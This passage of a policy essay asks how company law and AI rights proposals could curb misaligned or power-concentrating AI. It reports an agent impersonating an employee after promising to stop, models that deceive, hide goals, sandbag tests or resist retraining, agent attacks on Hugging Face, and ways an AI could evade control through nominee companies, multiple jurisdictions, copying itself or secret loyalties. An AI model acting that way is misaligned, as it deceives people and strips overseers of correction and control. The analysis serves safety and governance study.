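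But an AI system that decides consistently can repeat the same mistake in many cases. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 5,000 of 100,000 valid claims, more or less at random, and an AI system would wrongly refuse only 3,000. If 2,500 of those 3,000 refusals fall on the 5,000 seasonal workers among the claimants, half of the seasonal workers are wrongly denied benefits. Someone refused by a careless official may succeed by applying again, but a seasonal worker who reapplies to the AI system will probably get the same answer. However, a pattern this strong is easier to detect than scattered human errors, and the agency can correct it for everyone at once. The AI system is probably the better choice if someone is looking for such patterns and has the power to make the agency act on them.

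Some decisions also call for mercy or a conversation. Coglianese and Lehr (2017) accept that agencies should keep ways for officials to deal with the public with empathy. New Zealand's government similarly promises that automation will give case managers more time with clients, although a later government could cut the case managers instead.

Automation also gives elected leaders more direct control over an agency. A minister who wants stricter decisions from 5,000 officials has to issue guidance, train them and deal with their objections, and some of them may leak the plan. With an AI system, the minister could have someone raise the score needed for a disability pension from 60 to 70 in an afternoon. The agency would carry out a policy that voters had chosen faster and more faithfully, but if the minister didn't announce the change, thousands of people could lose their pensions before anyone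 outside the agency noticed. A law could require the agency to publish every such change before it takes effect, and let parliament reject the important ones.

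## Which dangers from misaligned AI these rules could reduce

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Mona, the agent running the Stockholm café, showed a minor form of this when it emailed officials under an employee's name after promising to stop. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites more worrying tests, in which AI models deceived people, hid their goals or resisted attempts to change them. These tests are evidence that misalignment exists, but the fear that more capable systems could cause a catastrophe rests on argument and expert opinion. In a 2023 survey, thousands of AI researchers gave an average estimate of about 19% for the chance that people lose control of future AI, causing human extinction or a similarly bad result.

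Legislators wrote most of the rules on AI-run organizations to address smaller problems, such as unpaid damages. The rules can reduce the larger dangers from misaligned AI only where the harm depends on something the law controls, such as a company, a bank account or a human signature.

### Companies as a route to money and influence

LoPucki argues that controlling a company would make an AI system more dangerous. Without one, it could still steal data or shut down computers, but with one it could also lease buildings, open bank accounts and have goods delivered. An AI system without a company could pretend to be a human being, but that is fraud, and business partners would eventually expect to meet the person. A company can send a different employee to each meeting without seeming odd. LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime, because a court cannot imprison them.

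The obvious way to stop an AI system from controlling a company is for registries or banks to require proof that a human controls it. When LoPucki wrote in 2018, the US Congress had spent nine years considering a bill that would only have required companies to name their controllers. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

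A nominee could get an AI system past a check that requires only a name. LoPucki also found a way around Delaware's requirement that directors be human. He formed a corporation, BA 230, whose certificate provides for management by an LLC instead of a board. Delaware accepted the filing, but this is weak evidence that the arrangement is valid, because a registrar does not rule on every clause of a certificate when filing it.

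An AI system could also protect itself by forming companies in many jurisdictions. In LoPucki's example, the system has a company in each of ten jurisdictions, and each jurisdiction has a 90% chance of banning algorithmic entities. On average, the system would keep one company. If the ten decisions are independent, it has about a 65% chance of keeping at least one.

Bayern thinks companies without humans add little to the danger, because an AI system could do the same things with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki replies that a collaborator would refuse to do some things, would fear prison or the disapproval of friends, and cannot make copies of himself. This reply works if the collaborator knows what the company is doing, but Ines, who owns the storage company and has promised never to interfere, would not restrain it at all. Requiring a human name on the register therefore reduces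 the danger very little. A rule could reduce it a good deal by giving a human the information and power to stop the company. Both argue from statutes and hypothetical cases, and neither has much evidence about how such companies behave.

Sometimes there will be no responsible human to find. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died. They suggest treating it like a ship, which a court can arrest and sell to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. Seizing the AI system's money could work much like seizing the bitcoin wallet in the earlier example. "Arresting" its software would be harder, because a copy could be running in another country within hours.

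### How every firm can comply while people lose control

People could lose influence even if no AI system hides or plans anything. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and states also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives those in power a reason to keep people educated and fairly content. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

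If AI systems do most of the work, people have less influence over companies and governments. Workers who are easy to replace gain little by striking, and consumers without wages have less to spend. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to competitors that don't.

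Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had told a similar story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions, and the managers gradually let it run their departments. The most automated companies make deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Critch calls the resulting network the "production web". It produces more and more, in pursuit of goals that do not include keeping people alive. By the time people understand this, they depend on the web too much to shut it down. In his story, if one company drops out, another takes its place.

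The rules in the earlier sections apply to one company at a time, so all of them could work without preventing such an outcome. Suppose a country has twenty food distributors. Each has enough capital, a clean audit and a competent officer who can switch off its AI system. Each earns a 3% profit on sales and spends another 2% of sales on human review that the law does not require. One distributor drops the extra review and cuts its prices by 2%. The others have to follow or lose customers, so soon all twenty do only the review that the law requires.

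Any of the twenty officers can still stop her own company, but her customers would buy from the other nineteen the next morning. If all twenty stopped together, the shops would run out of food. Nobody therefore has effective control of the country's food distribution, even though each officer has effective control of her own company.

Human ownership of AI-run companies would not necessarily prevent disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues describe a relative form, in which people could stay rich for a long time through shares or government payments but lose their say over what the economy is for. In the absolute form, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities.

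The evidence covers only small parts of this argument. The software company that doubled its output with less human review shows that one firm will trade oversight for speed, but not that a whole economy will. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their influence. This challenge is fair, because an economy whose customers have no wages might struggle to pay for new data centres. A proponent could answer that AI-run companies would become one another's customers, as they do in the production web.

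Legislators could do more by setting the same minimum requirement for a whole industry. If every distributor had to review 5% of its decisions by hand, none could undercut the others by reviewing fewer. A regulator could also test once a year whether the industry could deliver food for a week without its AI systems. But companies could avoid the requirement by moving the work abroad, and governments competing with other jurisdictions would be reluctant to set it high. The companies would also have money to lobby against it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that this kind of loss of control has no single responsible agent or defining event. Much of the remedy would therefore depend on how a society introduces AI and supports the people it displaces, which company law hardly covers. Kulveit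 and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### AI systems in the service of a few people

An AI system can be dangerous even when it does what its user wants. LoPucki writes that one reason to create an algorithmic entity is to avoid liability. If the software commits a crime after the founder has given up control, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the founder intended the crime, and may have to bring a lesser charge of recklessly launching the software.

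German law has a rule that nearly covers this. Owners of a GmbH must compensate the company for the resulting damage if they deliberately or through gross negligence let someone run it who is not allowed to be a director. The rule refers to a "person", so it probably doesn't cover software, but a legislature could extend it in one sentence. Owners could then avoid liability only by keeping a qualified human in charge or registering the company elsewhere.

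Governments face a worse version of the problem. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse, and that AI systems could do their work instead. The paper identifies three routes to a coup. A leader could openly deploy AI systems loyal to him personally, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others use, or a small group could get exclusive access to AI capabilities useful for a coup, such as hacking or planning.

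An official who refuses an order can alert the public even if someone else carries it out. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line carried out the order, but the public could see from the resignations that something was wrong. An obedient AI system would have sent the dismissal letter within a second, with no resignations to warn the public.

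Before a leader can rely on AI systems in this way, someone has to buy them and approve their instructions. These steps normally need human signatures, so a law can add checks to them. It could require two officials who do not answer to the same person to approve any change to a military system's instructions, and it could give a parliamentary committee its own copy of the logs. Auditors could search for secret loyalties before the system enters service, though a loyalty that appears only in response to a particular phrase might be very hard to find.

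A leader could get around these rules by appointing both officials, keeping the logs secret on grounds of national security, or declaring an emergency. A court could rule against the leader, but it would need police to enforce the ruling, and by then the police might rely on the same AI systems. The rules are therefore much more useful before such systems are put into use than after.

The case for this danger rests mostly on argument. There is good historical evidence that coups need cooperation, but no evidence yet of a coup carried out with AI. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* connects this danger to misalignment. The reader argues that someone attempting a coup with AI would have to trust it with power and could not easily use people to keep it in check, so a misaligned system might take the power for itself.

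### A system that acts outside the law

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without needing a company, a contract or anyone's signature. A more capable system that spread to stolen computers would have no registration for a state to cancel, and it might steal more money to replace what it lost to a fine. Salib and Goldstein add that the threat of further penalties hardly deters an AI system that already expects people to switch it off, because it has little more to lose.

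Company law can still affect what happens earlier. A developer trains such a system in data centres owned by companies with addresses, staff and bank accounts. An officer with real authority could refuse to run a model that had failed its tests, and an auditor could check whether she is able to refuse. A law could also make data centres identify anyone who rents a large amount of computing power, as banks identify their customers.

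Each of these measures can fail. The model may hide its abilities during tests, the developer may work in a country without such rules, and a system that can break into computers does not need to rent them. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that AI agents can cause serious trouble without any legal standing. People still disagree about whether a system could evade every government for months. If one could, the penalties in the earlier sections would be nearly useless against it and would help only by making its developer more careful beforehand.

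### AI systems designed to obey the law

If penalties do not work on an AI system, its developer could try to make it unwilling to break the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders. These agents would be loyal to their users only within the law.

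The alternative to a law-following AI agent is an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when that suits its user. Suppose the refrigeration fails at a storage company, and hiding the fault would save $30,000. If the company has a 2% chance of getting caught and paying a $500,000 fine, the expected fine is $10,000. A henchman would therefore hide the fault, while a law-following agent would refuse however small the chance of getting caught.

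Earlier writers on this subject mostly imagined programmers translating a few fixed rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current AI models can read a statute, look up recent cases and reason about both with some reliability. They want AI agents to obey mainly the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic rules on causing harm to others, rather than every law. Their case is strongest for government, where immunity protects officials and the state from many lawsuits. An agency would have to show that an AI agent follows the law before using it.

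In Technical.ly's *AIs could soon run businesses*, the law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay of Norm Ai propose training the AI systems that run LLCs on legal materials and having separate AI systems check their compliance. They also expect insurance to help. Businesses commonly refuse to deal with uninsured companies, so the AI system would have a reason to stay insurable.

This remedy would help most against a coup, because an AI system that refused an unlawful order would restore some of the protection that Richardson's refusal gave. It would also stop an AI system from running a criminal company. It would do almost nothing to prevent gradual disempowerment, because the twenty food distributors never break the law.

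The main objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI system a lasting motive to obey the law, or how to confirm that it has one. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds the legal side workable because the law already places duties on some bodies that are not full legal persons. She worries more about the technical side, since a system might obey the law only while people are testing it. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which models hid their goals, which is some evidence for this objection.

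O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI agents will not follow the law by default. They treat getting agents to do so as part of alignment research, and a more legitimate part than most, because elected legislatures wrote many of the rules. They propose testing agents before deploying them. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes this a condition for giving agents government power, and proposes that the tests include cases where someone instructs the agent to break the law. Such testing is a good safeguard for systems that behave the same way in tests and in use, but a much weaker one for systems that can recognize a test, which matter most for the fourth danger.

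Some readers doubt that law-following adds anything. A commenter on O'Keefe's earlier post *Law-Following AI 1* argues that an AI system that follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. O'Keefe replies that he means only a defined set of laws, and that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously obey the law than among agents that ignore it. His reply is stronger when the preferences are those of a would-be dictator, because an AI system that obeys the constitution would not help him. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) do not try to present a consensus.

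### Contracts and property for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein start from a case where developers have failed to align a capable AI system, and its goals conflict with human ones. Under current law, its owner may switch it off or retrain it at any time, and has good reason to, because a better aligned replacement would be worth more. The AI system therefore has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to act before it does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked.

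One proposal would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for basic wrongs, as companies already can. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be unenforceable, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue. But people and AI systems could make millions of small bargains, such as trading computing power for a new medicine. Each side would then have a reason not to attack the other, because it would lose the benefits of future bargains.

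To illustrate the effect, suppose an AI system gets 3 if it and people both keep the peace, 5 if only it attacks, 0 if only people attack, and 1 if both attack. People face the same payoffs. Trade adds 4 for each side as long as both keep the peace.

| AI system's choice | No trade, people keep the peace | No trade, people attack | Trade, people keep the peace | Trade, people attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
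| Keep the peace | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Attack | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Without trade, attacking always gives a better result. With trade, the AI system gets 7 from peace and only 5 from attacking peaceful people, so peace can last. But if it expects people to attack, it still does better by attacking too. With these numbers, trade makes peace stable once both sides trust each other, but it does not create that trust.

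Salib and Goldstein also argue against simply granting AI systems a right to continued existence. They say people could not credibly promise to respect it as the systems became more capable, and that it would benefit AI systems only at human expense, whereas trade benefits both. They point to evidence that countries that depend on each other economically are less likely to go to war. That evidence concerns humans, who cannot copy themselves quickly as AI systems can, so it applies to AI systems only by analogy.

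The main objection is that AI systems would use their rights to grow more powerful, as LoPucki fears. An AI system could trade peacefully for ten years, buy data centres and a robot factory, and attack when it was sure to win. Salib and Goldstein reply that where the rights would make a difference, they expect it to be beneficial, because the gains from future trade grow too. A court could also confiscate an AI system's property to punish it for violence, fraud or gathering too much power. Salib and Goldstein do not claim that this removes the danger.

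The reply depends on people still having something to sell. Suppose an AI system earns $1,000 an hour from drug research and needs its accounts done. It could do them itself in one hour, while a person would take ten hours at $40 each. Paying the person $400 frees an hour worth $1,000, so the AI system hires the person even though it is the better accountant. Salib and Goldstein use this principle of comparative advantage to argue that human work may keep its value for longer than many people expect. But the example assumes that the AI system's time is scarce. If it could run another copy of itself for $5 an hour, it would have the copy do the accounts. People might then still have land or computing power to sell, as long as the law protected their ownership.

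A fine also deters only if it falls on the system that misbehaved. AXRP's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) discusses which AI systems should get rights and how to tell one from another. The A-corp is one proposed answer.

O'Keefe and colleagues' remedy depends on developers succeeding in shaping what an AI system is willing to do, while Salib and Goldstein want a reason for peace that still works if developers fail. The two remedies also need different changes to the law. Tennessee could impose duties on AI agents and keep its exclusion law, but it would have to amend that law before an AI system could own property or enforce a contract in its own name.
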